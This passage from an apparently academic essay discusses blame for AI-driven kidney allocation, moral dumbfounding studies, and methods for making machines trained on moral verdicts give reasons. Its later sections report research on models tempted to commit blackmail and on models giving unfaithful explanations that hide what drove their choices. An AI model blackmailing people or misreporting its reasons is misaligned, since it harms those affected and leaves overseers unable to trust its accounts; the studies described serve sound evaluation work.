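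Each standard assumes a view of what deployers owe. The first treats the deployer like an employer who must answer for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues mention arguments for this view but do not endorse it, and anyone who rejects it can say that P099 did nothing odd. The second resembles the way American law usually divides the share of a defendant who cannot pay. The 73% figure therefore measures how often people depart from one view of what deployers owe. The 27% figure is better evidence that people shift fault towards users and victims, because in those answers the deployer received less than a proportionate part of the machine's share.

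Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the machine, because people who divide fault twice might answer slightly differently the second time. No group repeated the task without learning that the system could not be at fault. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case and might talk one another out of an answer like P033's.

In the kidney case, the family's lawyer would have reason to worry about blame shifting to the coordinator, much as Elish's moral crumple zone predicts. Blame would be less likely to shift to the older patient, who did nothing except wait for a kidney, whereas the victims in these stories had often been careless, for example by ignoring advice to make backups.

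### Learned behaviour and written rules

None of these results shows whether people judge a company differently when its machine learned from human verdicts than when somebody wrote its rules. Chen and Xie told participants that engineers had programmed the robot, but not whether the engineers wrote instructions or trained it on data. They say it is an open question whether this matters, and suggest that people may judge written instructions more strictly because they seem more deliberate. If so, the public would be harder on a committee that wrote "younger patients first" than on a company whose software learned the same preference from the residents.

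Other results suggest that the company would not gain much. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment judged a developer that had not tested its system about as harshly as one that had knowingly released a dangerous system, so people may blame a company heavily even without a deliberate plan. In Lima and colleagues' hospital stories, telling participants that the system had learned from past decisions did not significantly change blame, but it also barely changed how much control they thought the developer had.

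Learning from past decisions also differs from learning from moral verdicts. The kidney company can say that it only did what the residents wanted, and people might accept this excuse or think that the company was using the residents to avoid blame. Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nguyen and colleagues gave participants anyone like the residents to blame.

A good test would describe the same two patients, the same ranking and the same death to every participant. One group would read that a committee had written the rule, another that the software had learned it from residents' choices, and a third that the residents had also explained their choices. The company would have to be equally careful in all three versions, since otherwise participants might only be reacting to its carelessness. Participants would also need to know whether most residents would have agreed with the ranking, because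 people may blame a company that accurately copied an unfair preference differently from one that misread a fair preference. They would rate the residents, the company, the hospital, the coordinator and the software separately, and say how much control each had.

For now, we can reasonably expect a sizeable minority of people, and perhaps a majority, to put some blame on the kidney software. We can also expect people to blame the company strongly if they learned that it had skipped an obvious test. But we cannot infer that training on bare verdicts would make people blame the company more or less than writing a rule would, or that they would excuse the residents. The evidence is also limited because almost all the participants described here lived in rich countries, and most were Americans who had signed up to take surveys online.

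### Popular blame and deserved blame

Even a perfect experiment on the kidney case would only show whom people blame, and people could be wrong. Carro and Lagnado's results probably include an example. Participants blamed Brown much less when the story described the AI system as two components instead of one. Brown made the same request in both versions, and it is hard to see why he would deserve less blame just because engineers had divided the program differently.

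Popular reactions can still matter in arguments about who deserves blame, because philosophers often appeal to them. For example, Lauwaert and Oimann's argument from the child soldier would be somewhat weaker if most people in an experiment did not hold the officer responsible. But a philosopher could still defend the conclusion by explaining why the officer's knowledge and choices make the officer responsible.

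The objection to letting the residents' majority decide who gets a kidney also applies here. Suppose 70% of people in a survey blamed the coordinator for accepting the ranking. The coordinator could fairly ask what they should have done differently, and nobody could answer from the percentage alone. Some of the 70% might think the coordinator should have read the figures on the screen, while others might want to blame whoever handled the decision last. Only the first group would have given a reason the coordinator could accept or dispute.

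## Whether people's moral verdicts rest on reasons that can be recovered

The kidney company could have asked the residents to explain their choices, but this would have helped only if the residents knew why they had made them. Some psychologists think people often reach a moral verdict without knowing why, and make up a reason when asked. If so, the company might have learned little from the explanations about what produced the verdicts.

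### Running out of reasons

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed people about stories meant to be shocking but harmless. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex while on holiday together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards, but decide not to do it again. The interviewer asked whether this was OK and then challenged any reason a participant gave for disapproving. For example, if someone worried that the siblings would be hurt, the interviewer could reply that no harm was done.

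*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of participants said at first that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and 32% said so by the end, while the other 68% still disapproved. Haidt later wrote that many people end up saying they can't explain why the behaviour is wrong but just know that it is. He and his co-authors called this *moral dumbfounding*, which means stubbornly holding on to a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, without reasons to support it. Haidt proposed that people first feel a flash of revulsion that makes them judge the act wrong, and only then look for reasons.

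Moral dumbfounding became a very influential idea, although the evidence for it was thin. A doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), points out that the direct evidence was limited to a single study. That study came out as a report from a university psychology department.

### Reasons the interviewers did not accept

Royzman and colleagues think most participants had reasons that the interviewers refused to count. They imagine a woman called Cassie, who eats tuna only if it was caught without harming dolphins. A colleague offers her a can and assures her that it meets her standard, but she still refuses it. She is unreasonable only if she believes him and has no other objection to the gift. Similarly, a participant is dumbfounded only if they accept that Julie and Mark did no harm and think only harm could make the act wrong.

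Many participants may not have believed the story's claim that incest between the siblings Julie and Mark did no harm. People find it hard to set aside their beliefs about the real world because a story tells them to. In a 1980 experiment that Royzman and colleagues describe, participants read cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, or worse ones. The experimenters then told them that this evidence was worthless, but the participants went on judging much as if it were sound. Somebody who thinks incest damages families may likewise go on thinking so, whatever the story says. They may also stop mentioning this objection once the interviewer has rejected it, because repeating it would make them seem rude or slow to understand. Other participants may have had objections that did not depend on harm, for example that the siblings were irresponsible or had broken a rule that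 everyone should keep.

Royzman and colleagues tested these suspicions in three studies. In the first, they asked 24 students how believable they found parts of the story. The students mostly accepted that the siblings would keep their secret. But across the studies, participants tended to doubt that the siblings had done no harm. The researchers also got participants to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding, which the participants later took back. After allowing for participants' beliefs about harm and the standards they used to judge the act, the researchers estimated that the rate of dumbfounding was about zero.

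Later studies have produced figures between these extremes. In a 2017 replication, McHugh and colleagues counted a response as dumbfounding if the participant said that the act was "just wrong" or admitted to having no reasons. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, calculates from their data that 32% of the participants who called a story wrong gave at least one such response. The earlier 68% is not directly comparable, because it includes everyone who kept disapproving, whether or not they had run out of reasons. In 2019, Stanley and colleagues found that participants believed the supposedly harmless acts could do harm, and that drawing attention to the possible harm made them judge the acts more harshly.

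Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a reason. McHugh and colleagues do not count "because it's incest", but Stanley and colleagues do. Malle thinks "it's just wrong" only repeats the verdict, whereas naming the rule someone broke is a fair attempt to justify it.

The kidney company would face the same problem. A resident who writes "because she's younger" tells the company which rule they followed, but not why youth should count. That explanation would not help the company decide what to do when the younger patient has less to gain.

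### Principles that people follow but cannot state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, raise a different objection to the dumbfounding study. People may be unable to say what makes incest wrong, but their verdict requires only the rule that siblings should not have sex, which everyone can state. Researchers must establish which principles people follow before they can find out whether people know them.

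They did this with pairs of stories that differed in only one respect. In several of the stories, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, so that his body slows the boxcar. Three other stories each change one thing:

- Jeff lets the man fall by *not* pulling a lever that would have prevented it. People who judge Evan more harshly follow the *action principle*, that harm caused by acting is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act.
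- Frank pushes the man with his own hands. People who judge Frank more harshly than Evan follow the *contact principle*, that harm is worse if it involves touching the victim.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar down a side track, and the lever also happens to drop a man in front of it. People who judge Evan more harshly than Dennis follow the *intention principle*, that harm is worse as a means to a goal than as a foreseen side effect.

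Visitors to a website rated stories like these from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each principle. Average ratings from 332 people differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. Cushman and colleagues then showed participants some of the pairs on which their own ratings had followed a principle, and asked them to justify rating the two stories differently. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings.

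The table shows what the 526 usable justifications contained. A column can add up to more than 100% because one justification could contain several of these things.

| What the participant did | Action principle | Contact principle | Intention principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient justification | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Named a principle that did not fit their own ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
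| Was unsure how to justify the ratings, or could not | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that the stories differed morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Claimed to have made a mistake, or added facts to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most people could explain why they judged acts more harshly than failures to act, but fewer than a third could explain why they rated harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect. People could often see that physical contact had influenced their judgement, but they did not always approve of that influence. One participant admitted to having been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man.

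A person who gives a sufficient justification may not have reasoned that way at the time, because they might have worked it out only when they saw the two stories side by side. Cushman and colleagues accept that their method is therefore better at showing that people lack access to a principle than at showing that they have it.

The low figure for the intention principle is also open to doubt, because in four of its six pairs the average ratings differed by only about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Some participants may have rated the two stories differently by chance. They would then have had no principle to state, and those who said they had made a mistake may have been right. Cushman and colleagues found that the three principles still differed after they took the size of the rating differences into account. But this check compared only 18 pairs of stories, so chance might still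 explain some of the failures to state the principle.

### A larger test of the intention principle

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected moral judgements from about 5,000 visitors to a website. In one story, Denise turns a runaway train away from five people and towards one, and 89% of participants thought this was permissible. In another, Frank shoves a large man off a footbridge to stop the train, and 11% thought that was permissible.

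The researchers analysed the explanations of 597 people who approved of Denise's act but not Frank's. They discarded 267 because the person had written nothing or added an assumption, such as that men walking on a railway line are reckless. Of the remaining 330, 30% gave a sufficient explanation. The figure was 41% among those who had read moral philosophy and 27% among those who had not.

These two stories differ in several ways, so Hauser and colleagues wrote another pair to isolate the intention principle. Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that sends a train down a side track, where it kills one man instead of five. Ned's train slows down because it hits the man, while Oscar's slows down because it hits a heavy object behind the man, so the man's death does not help anyone in Oscar's case. Of the people asked, 56% thought Ned's act was permissible and 72% thought Oscar's was.

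People who read both stories in one sitting nearly always gave the same answer to both, so the researchers went back to people who had read only one, about 20 weeks later on average, and showed them the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 approved of Oscar's act but not Ned's. The researchers discarded 45 of their explanations for the same reasons as before. Only three of the remaining 23 were sufficient.

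Malle thinks it unreasonable to expect ordinary people to justify their judgements with philosophical doctrines, but Hauser and colleagues did not demand this. They accepted any real difference between the stories as a justification, even one that most people would find morally irrelevant.

The discarded explanations are a bigger problem. The share of the 597 people who could explain their verdicts would be about 17% if none of the 267 in that group had a real reason, and about 61% if all of them did. The true figure must be below 61%, since some of the 267 wrote nothing. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people added assumptions because they couldn't explain their verdicts. Royzman and colleagues would presumably reply that someone who thinks the men on the track were reckless may have judged the story on that basis from the start.

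Another difficulty is that some of the 68 people may have changed their minds about such cases during the 20-week gap. A group that judged the same story twice would have shown how often this happens, but the study did not include one.

The intention principle may not be specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the differences between acting and failing to act, and between a means and a side effect, also affect people's non-moral judgements of events, and that these judgements partly explain their moral verdicts. If so, a researcher could discover exactly what influences someone's verdicts without finding anything the person would offer as a moral reason.

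### Four kinds of moral judgement

People may also be better at explaining some kinds of moral judgement than others. Malle distinguishes four, which researchers often treat as one.

| Kind of judgement | An example from the kidney case | What people take into account | How they can defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "This death is terrible" | What happened | By pointing to what is bad about it, and little else |
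| Norm judgement | "The 60-year-old should get the kidney" | An action, usually one that nobody has taken yet | Sometimes by mentioning consequences or values |
| Wrongness | "It was wrong to pass over the older patient" | An intentional action and the reasons for it | By naming the rule and saying that the person broke it on purpose |
| Blame | "The hospital is to blame for the death" | Who caused the harm, whether they meant to, why they did it, and whether they could and should have prevented it | By giving any of this information |

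Malle argues that blame draws on more information than other moral judgements and that people expect one another to justify it. Anyone who blames a colleague for an accident should be ready for replies such as "I couldn't possibly have known". In a study he cites, participants who thought aloud could easily explain whom they blamed and why.

The evidence that people judge wrongness, permissibility and blame separately is mixed. In one experiment by Malle and colleagues, 65% of participants said it was permissible to divert a train to save several people at the cost of one. If "wrong" meant the same as "not permissible", about 35% of a similar group should have called this wrong, but 49% did. But Malle also describes studies in which people gave very similar ratings whether researchers asked if an act was wrong, forbidden or blameworthy. He suspects that participants treated these questions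 as the same because they were rating acts that somebody had already performed.

The company collected residents' choices about who should get a kidney, which are norm judgements. If Malle is right, people find this kind of judgement fairly hard to defend. After the older patient's death, the family will want to know whether anyone is to blame. Answering that requires information about causes, intentions and precautions, and the residents' choices contain none of it. Malle's distinction is also a reason not to generalise from dumbfounding. Even if people cannot say why incest is wrong, they might be able to say why they blame a hospital.

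### Asking the same question again

A person's reasons are hard to recover if their verdict keeps changing. When Boerstler and colleagues repeated their kidney comparisons, people changed their answers to the controversial ones about 10 to 18% of the time on average. They did so more often when they took longer to answer and found the decision difficult.

People who change their answer to the same comparison may still have a settled view. The models that designers fit to people's verdicts usually assume a fixed set of weights plus some random error. Somebody who fits this description will hardly ever change their answer when the weights strongly favour one patient, but will often change it when the two are close. People do change their answers mostly on hard comparisons, which is consistent with this description. It is also consistent with people having clear views about easy cases and none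 about hard ones.

In either case, recording a single answer is risky. Suppose a resident would choose the 60-year-old 85% of the time. If the company asked once, it would have a 15% chance of recording the opposite answer. If each answer were independent of the others, asking twice would produce two different answers about 26% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), and taking the majority of three answers would cut the risk of recording the unusual one to about 6%. For a resident who chooses each patient half the time, repeating the question would show that there was no preference to record.

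Some people also decide in ways that a simple model cannot reproduce. P18, whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed, ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. A weighted sum cannot do this, because if eight years of waiting affects the result, two years must have a quarter of that effect. A model fitted to P18's choices could therefore predict most of them correctly and still misrepresent how P18 makes them.

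A few of the interviewees also changed their minds while explaining themselves, so asking people to explain their views may change those views as well as record them. Some people may be thinking about the question for the first time.

### What a designer should do about it

The experiments suggest that a respondent may be following a stable principle they can state, a stable principle they cannot state, or no stable principle. Which of these applies can vary between factors for the same person, as it seems to have done with action and intention for Cushman and colleagues' participants.

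Explanations are most useful when residents can state the principle behind their choices, because the company can then distinguish between residents who made the same choices for different reasons. The company can also check each explanation against the resident's choices. A resident who claims to care only about benefit should choose a 60-year-old who would gain 9 years over a 30-year-old who would gain 4. If they don't, their explanation is incomplete or wrong, and the company can ask them about it.

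When a resident follows a principle they cannot state, asking for an explanation may do more harm than good, because the resident may invent a plausible one and the company might build it into its software. The company would do better to copy Cushman and colleagues' method and change one fact about the patients at a time, or to use a program that looks for principles in people's verdicts. It could then describe the principle it had found and ask the resident whether to follow it. Some residents would probably disown it, as some participants disowned the contact principle. In that case, what the resident now thinks seems a better guide than their earlier verdicts, since hardly anyone would want a hospital to act on a principle they reject.

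If a resident has no stable principle, the company cannot recover one from their verdicts. Collecting more verdicts will give a more precise average of answers that could easily have been different, and an explanation will describe whatever the resident thought of at the time. The company could leave such answers out, though this would give more say to people with firm opinions. It could also give residents information and time to form a view, as a citizens' panel might. This would produce a new judgement rather than record an old one, but the residents could at least defend it.

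A company that collects each verdict once and without reasons cannot tell these residents apart. It will fit weights to every resident's verdicts, and the weights will look equally precise whether or not they describe a principle.

### Whether we should expect more of machines than of people

It may seem unfair to complain that the software cannot give a reason for putting the young first if a resident cannot give one either. We let people, including experts, make moral decisions every day without checking that they can state their principles. Awad, Levine and colleagues write in *Computational ethics* that when hospitals have to ration care in an emergency, clinicians often rely on principles they may not be aware of, which may vary between clinicians and may not even be consistent. If we accept these clinicians' decisions, the argument goes, we should not reject a machine merely because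 it cannot give reasons. The kidney software is at least consistent, since it always ranks the same two patients the same way.

This argument from parity is right that we should not compare machines to an imaginary doctor who always knows exactly why she decided as she did. But it leaves out the fact that a person's verdict often does not settle the matter.

We can question people about their moral verdicts. If a doctor gave the kidney to the 30-year-old, the family could ask whether she had read the figures for years gained and whether she would have done the same if the patients' ages had been reversed. Even a doctor who could not state her principle could answer these questions, and her answers might reveal a mistake. Malle suggests that people may also think more carefully about whom to blame because they expect to have to defend their judgement. A doctor who knows that a family may question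 her has a similar reason to take care, which an anonymous resident choosing between imaginary patients lacks.

People can also reconsider their verdicts. Even in the dumbfounding study, where the interviewers' arguments are supposed to have failed, the proportion who thought the siblings' behaviour was OK rose from 20% to 32%. In Cushman and colleagues' experiment, some people decided that physical contact should not have mattered to them. The kidney software cannot reject the weight it gives to youth, so somebody at the company has to decide that the weight is wrong and change it.

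Finally, we can hold people to what they say. Suppose the doctor tells the family that she always puts younger patients first. Even if she thought of this reason only afterwards, she has committed herself to it. The family can object to the rule, and the next family can complain if she breaks it. Such commitments are less useful if people's stated principles don't guide their later decisions, and the experiments give some reason to worry that they don't. A hospital could reduce the problem by recording the reasons its doctors give and comparing them with their later decisions.

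A defender of parity could answer that we can question software too. An engineer can test it on thousands of pairs of patients and learn more about how it ranks them than any interview would reveal about how a doctor does. But these tests show only what the software will do, not whether that is right. The difference between software and a doctor is smaller when the software can discuss its decisions in ordinary language, provided that an objection it accepts also changes how it decides the next case.

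The parity argument also wrongly compares the software with a resident choosing between the two patients with a click, which the hospital would never have allowed. The hospital's alternatives were a committee, a written rule or a doctor, and with any of these the family would have somebody to question. If the residents had no reasons for their verdicts, that would be an objection to ranking patients by those verdicts, and copying them into software would not remove it.

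This evidence partly excuses the company. If most residents could not have explained their choices, the company lost less by not asking than it seemed to, and is harder to blame for not having their reasons. But the same evidence should have made the company doubt that one unexplained choice per pair showed what a resident really thought. It could have repeated some questions and changed one fact at a time in others, without asking residents to explain anything.

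## How a machine trained on verdicts can give reasons

Even if most residents could not have said why they chose younger patients, the dead patient's family will still ask the hospital why the kidney went to the 30-year-old. They may want to know what made the software rank the patients that way, or why the ranking was right. The first question calls for a *faithful explanation*, which names the factors that produced the decision, and the second calls for a *justification*, which gives a good moral reason for it. "The software gives a lot of points for youth" could be a faithful explanation without justifying anything, and a hospital could offer an excellent justification that had no influence on the software.

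A company that wants to offer either has four main options. It can use a model simple enough to read, explain a more complicated one afterwards, train the machine on reasons as well as verdicts, or have a language model generate an explanation of its own verdicts.

### Fitting a model that people can read

Anyone can inspect a model that is just a short list of weights, but designers often worry that a model this simple will predict people's verdicts badly. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose a way to build a simple model that predicts about as well as a complicated one. They tried it on 15,226,477 decisions from the Moral Machine, all about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

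Their simple model gives each group a value:

v = (u₁l₁ + u₂l₂ + … + u₂₀l₂₀) + (λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂).

Here l₁ is the number of characters of the first type in the group, such as girls, and u₁ is how much each of them counts. The model sets f₁ to 1 if the car must swerve to save the group, and f₂ to 1 if the group is crossing illegally. Otherwise they are 0. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are the penalties for each. The higher a group's value compared with the other group's, the more people the model expects to save it. The method then has five steps:

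1. Train a flexible model on the same decisions. Agrawal and colleagues used a neural network with more than three thousand adjustable numbers, which can pick up combinations of facts that nobody has listed.
2. Find the dilemmas in which the simple model's predictions differ most from the network's.
3. Look for what these dilemmas have in common and state it as a principle.
4. Add the principle to the simple model, fit the weights again, and repeat until the two models predict about equally well.
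5. Test the principles on new participants.

It may seem odd to compare the simple model with another model when people's actual answers are available, but the answers contain random errors. If f is the true pattern, g is the simple model's prediction and the errors have variance σ², then the average squared gap between the simple model and the answers is

E[(f − g)²] + σ².

Only the first part shows what the simple model has missed. The second would remain even if the simple model were perfect. With so many dilemmas, the largest gaps are mostly due to chance. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four people and save a dog and three cats. The simple model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people, so the 99.4% figure is probably wrong and the models' predictions about right.

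With enough data, a network's predictions come closer to the true pattern than the raw answers do. Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had enough data once the network predicted better than the simple model. Where the two models then disagree, the simple model has probably made an avoidable error, which is why they call the method *scientific regret minimisation*.

The largest of these errors involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one such dilemma, 30% of 2,541 participants chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27%, but the simple model predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that people come before animals, and they added other principles in later rounds.

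| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| With six principles added, such as people before animals and young before old | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts added, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two factors added | 76.4% |
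| With combinations of three factors added | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The improvement is only 1.2 percentage points, but there was little room for more, because even giving the most common answer to every dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues then registered predictions for three of the patterns and tested them on 2,086 new participants. When the alternative was to save a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people. They also seemed to hold illegal crossing against children less when no adult was with them, although only three of the four differences predicted for this pattern were statistically significant. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a man rather than a woman, or a large person rather than an athlete, participants treated that person almost as if they were crossing illegally,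 whereas they gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt.

If the hospital ranked patients with such a model, it could explain any ranking faithfully, because the weights are the rule that the software follows. But the weights might not justify the ranking. A designer who learns that people are more willing to sacrifice criminals still has to decide whether a machine should follow that preference.

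The method does not reveal people's reasons either. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants were lenient towards children because children often do not know they are doing wrong. That would be a good reason, but the researchers took it from legal theory, not from the participants. The patterns also come from millions of pooled answers, so some participants may not have followed them.

This method would not have helped the kidney company. Youth and benefit went together in all its training pairs, so a network and a simple model could agree on every pair, leaving no errors to investigate. But it could help with other faults. If many residents ignored small differences in waiting time, as P18 did, a network could learn this from their choices, and the simple model's errors would show that something was missing from it.

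### Explaining a ranking afterwards

If the company has already built a system that nobody can read, the company can still try to work out which facts about the patients mattered and produce a post-hoc explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, which fit a simple model to a complicated system's behaviour in cases close to the one being explained. Roughly, an engineer changes a few facts about the patients, runs each new version through the system, and looks for weights for those facts that predict the results.

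If the kidney software with the units error were hidden inside such a system, the engineer could vary age and benefit separately and recover the 1.44 points the 30-year-old gains for youth and the 0.05 lost on benefit. Age accounts for about 97% of the points that separate the two patients, so "age" is the correct explanation.

The method examines only the finished system, so its report would be the same, and equally correct, in three different situations. The residents might have thought that the young have a stronger claim. They might have cared only about benefit and used age as a rough guide to it. Or they might have had no strong view about age, and the engineer's choice of units might have produced the weight. In the first situation, the hospital could at least tell the family what the residents valued. In the second, the residents' concern for benefit supports the other patient, and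 in the third there is no reason to give.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) mention a related problem in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*. An explanation may describe the system's output or the process that produced the data, and it can be unclear which. A family that hears "age was the main factor" might reasonably take this as information about the residents, when it is only about the software.

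A post-hoc explanation can also be wrong about the software. Suppose the engineer tests only pairs like those the residents saw. On these, the software gives the same leads as the benefit rule, which ignores age. If the engineer is looking for a single factor, they might therefore pick benefit, and the hospital could tell the family in good faith that its software goes by years of life gained. But that rule would have put the 60-year-old first, and the software did the opposite. The engineer would have found the mistake by testing variations of the real case.

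An accurate explanation that sounds respectable may still need further investigation. Awad and colleagues imagine an algorithm that gives kidneys to patients in better general health. Poorer patients tend to have more illnesses, so the algorithm could put them at a disadvantage without using any information about money. They also point out that when an algorithm reveals a factor behind doctors' decisions, the factor may be ethically sound or a bias. They think ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, would have to decide which.

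### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

The company could also collect the residents' reasons for their verdicts. If it checked those reasons against the verdicts, it could tell apart people who chose the same patient for different reasons.

Some evidence suggests that reasons also help a machine handle new cases. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compares language models trained on answers alone with models trained on answers and written rationales. Rationales improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, especially for smaller models. But the study tested language understanding, not moral judgement.

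The AI company Anthropic reports a comparison closer to moral decisions. Its *Teaching Claude Why* says that showing Claude models examples of good behaviour was often not enough, and that teaching them to explain why some actions are better worked best, along with fuller descriptions of Claude's character. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, Clauday's summary of that work, gives figures for a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail. Training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical deliberation added reduced it to 3%.

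These figures come second-hand from a company testing its own models, and refusing to blackmail someone is not quite a moral verdict. A good score on one test can also mislead, since Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test could improve the score without improving performance on a separate assessment. The results still suggest that a machine learns less from examples without reasons, but they do not show that the reasons Claude gives are the ones that drive its behaviour.

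A developer can also write down its principles first. AI companies publish documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a method in which a model learns first from texts that discuss such a document and the reasons behind it, and only then from examples. The researchers were concerned that examples may not be enough to determine what the model should do in other cases, a concern that would apply equally to the kidney company. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, this method made a model follow its intended values significantly better, even in situations that were not in its training.

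Written principles are of little use unless they are clear and consistent. According to a summary by Anthropic, researchers put more than 300,000 questions about conflicts between values to models from four companies and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the models' specifications. A hospital that promised both to "maximise benefit" and to "give everyone a fair chance" would have the same problem until it said which comes first.

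In these methods, what the model learns about reasons is spread through its weights. Some researchers instead keep the reasons in an explicit theory. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) presents an agent that learns by trial and error but may choose only actions that its theory of reasons permits. A person acting as moral judge gives it feedback on particular cases, and the agent updates the theory. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains how this makes correction easier. For example, an agent might have a reason to rescue a drowning person and a reason not to push anyone off a bridge on the way. If it prioritizes the wrong reason, the judge can correct the order directly.

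A kidney system built like this might hold two reasons for favouring a patient, that they would gain more years or that they are younger, and a ranking of the two. If it put the 30-year-old first, the hospital could see that it had ranked youth above years gained, and a doctor could object. The explanation would be faithful, because the theory limits what the system can do, and it would consist of moral reasons. But it would justify the decision only if those reasons and their ranking were sound. The system also could not consider a reason that nobody had taught it, such as a broken promise.

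A machine trained on reasons may learn only how reasons sound. In *Follow the Norm* (2026), a model trained on examples of norm-breaking gave justifications with 2.1 times as many words about self-interest as a model trained on norm-following. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a language model's moral judgement by having it judge its own arguments in a tournament and rewarding the better ones. It concludes that training can make moral decisions more consistent without making them better. A company that rewarded its software for convincing explanations would run a similar risk.

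### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can also choose between two patients and explain its choice in the same reply, without special training on reasons. The explanation usually reads well, so it is important to know whether it is true. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different tests may measure different things and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

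In most earlier tests, researchers hid a cue in a question, such as a hint towards one answer, and checked whether the model mentioned using it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models could give fluent explanations that left out what had influenced them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found similar failures in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Mayne and colleagues point out that such cues influence newer models less often, so this kind of test now reveals less.

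Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help you predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions about matters such as heart disease, income and Moral Machine dilemmas. Other models then predicted how each would answer a slightly different question, first without seeing its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

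gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, the gain would be 50%, because accuracy would have risen by 10 of a possible 20 percentage points. Across all 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations produced gains, ranging from 11% to 37%. But the average gain was only 6% for the Moral Machine dilemmas, the lowest of the seven sets of questions, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. If accuracy without an explanation were 80%, a gain of 6% would raise it only to 81.2%.

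A model's explanation of its choice can mislead. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men. The women survived both times, so the stated principle cannot fully explain its choices. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. For most models, between 5% and 10% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong.

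A model that answers at random will score badly however accurate its explanations are, because its answers cannot be predicted. A check on two models suggested that randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall. An explanation might also help with prediction without describing what happened inside the model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain in prediction fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Models seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack, but another model's explanation provided most of the gain. The models tested include versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and results may differ for newer ones.

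*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for mismatches between what models choose and how they defend it. The researchers collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and had language models score them on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of responses were in the top two stages, whereas most adults reason at lower ones. Most models' choices broadly fitted their justifications, but some models used high-minded language to defend choices that the researchers linked to lower stages.

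This is weaker evidence than the swapped dilemma, because the same choice can often be defended at several stages. One person might refuse to steal medicine for fear of prison, and another out of respect for other people's rights. Longer reasoning may not help much either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made models' moral verdicts only a little more stable.

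People may still find the explanations convincing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people could find models' moral justifications as good as those of professional ethicists, or better. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues in which people preferred models' moral judgements and were only modestly better than chance at identifying the machine's. Both studies used earlier models, but if their findings still hold, a grieving family might prefer a language model's account to a surgeon's even when the surgeon's is more accurate.

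A language model's stated reason can be a good reason even if it did not produce the decision. If the model writes that a kidney should go to whoever will benefit most, a doctor can consider that argument on its merits and adopt it. But the doctor must then check that the model's ranking of patients follows from it. A hospital that passed on the text unchecked would be giving a patient's family a justification for a decision that might have had another cause.

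### How much explanation each kind of machine needs

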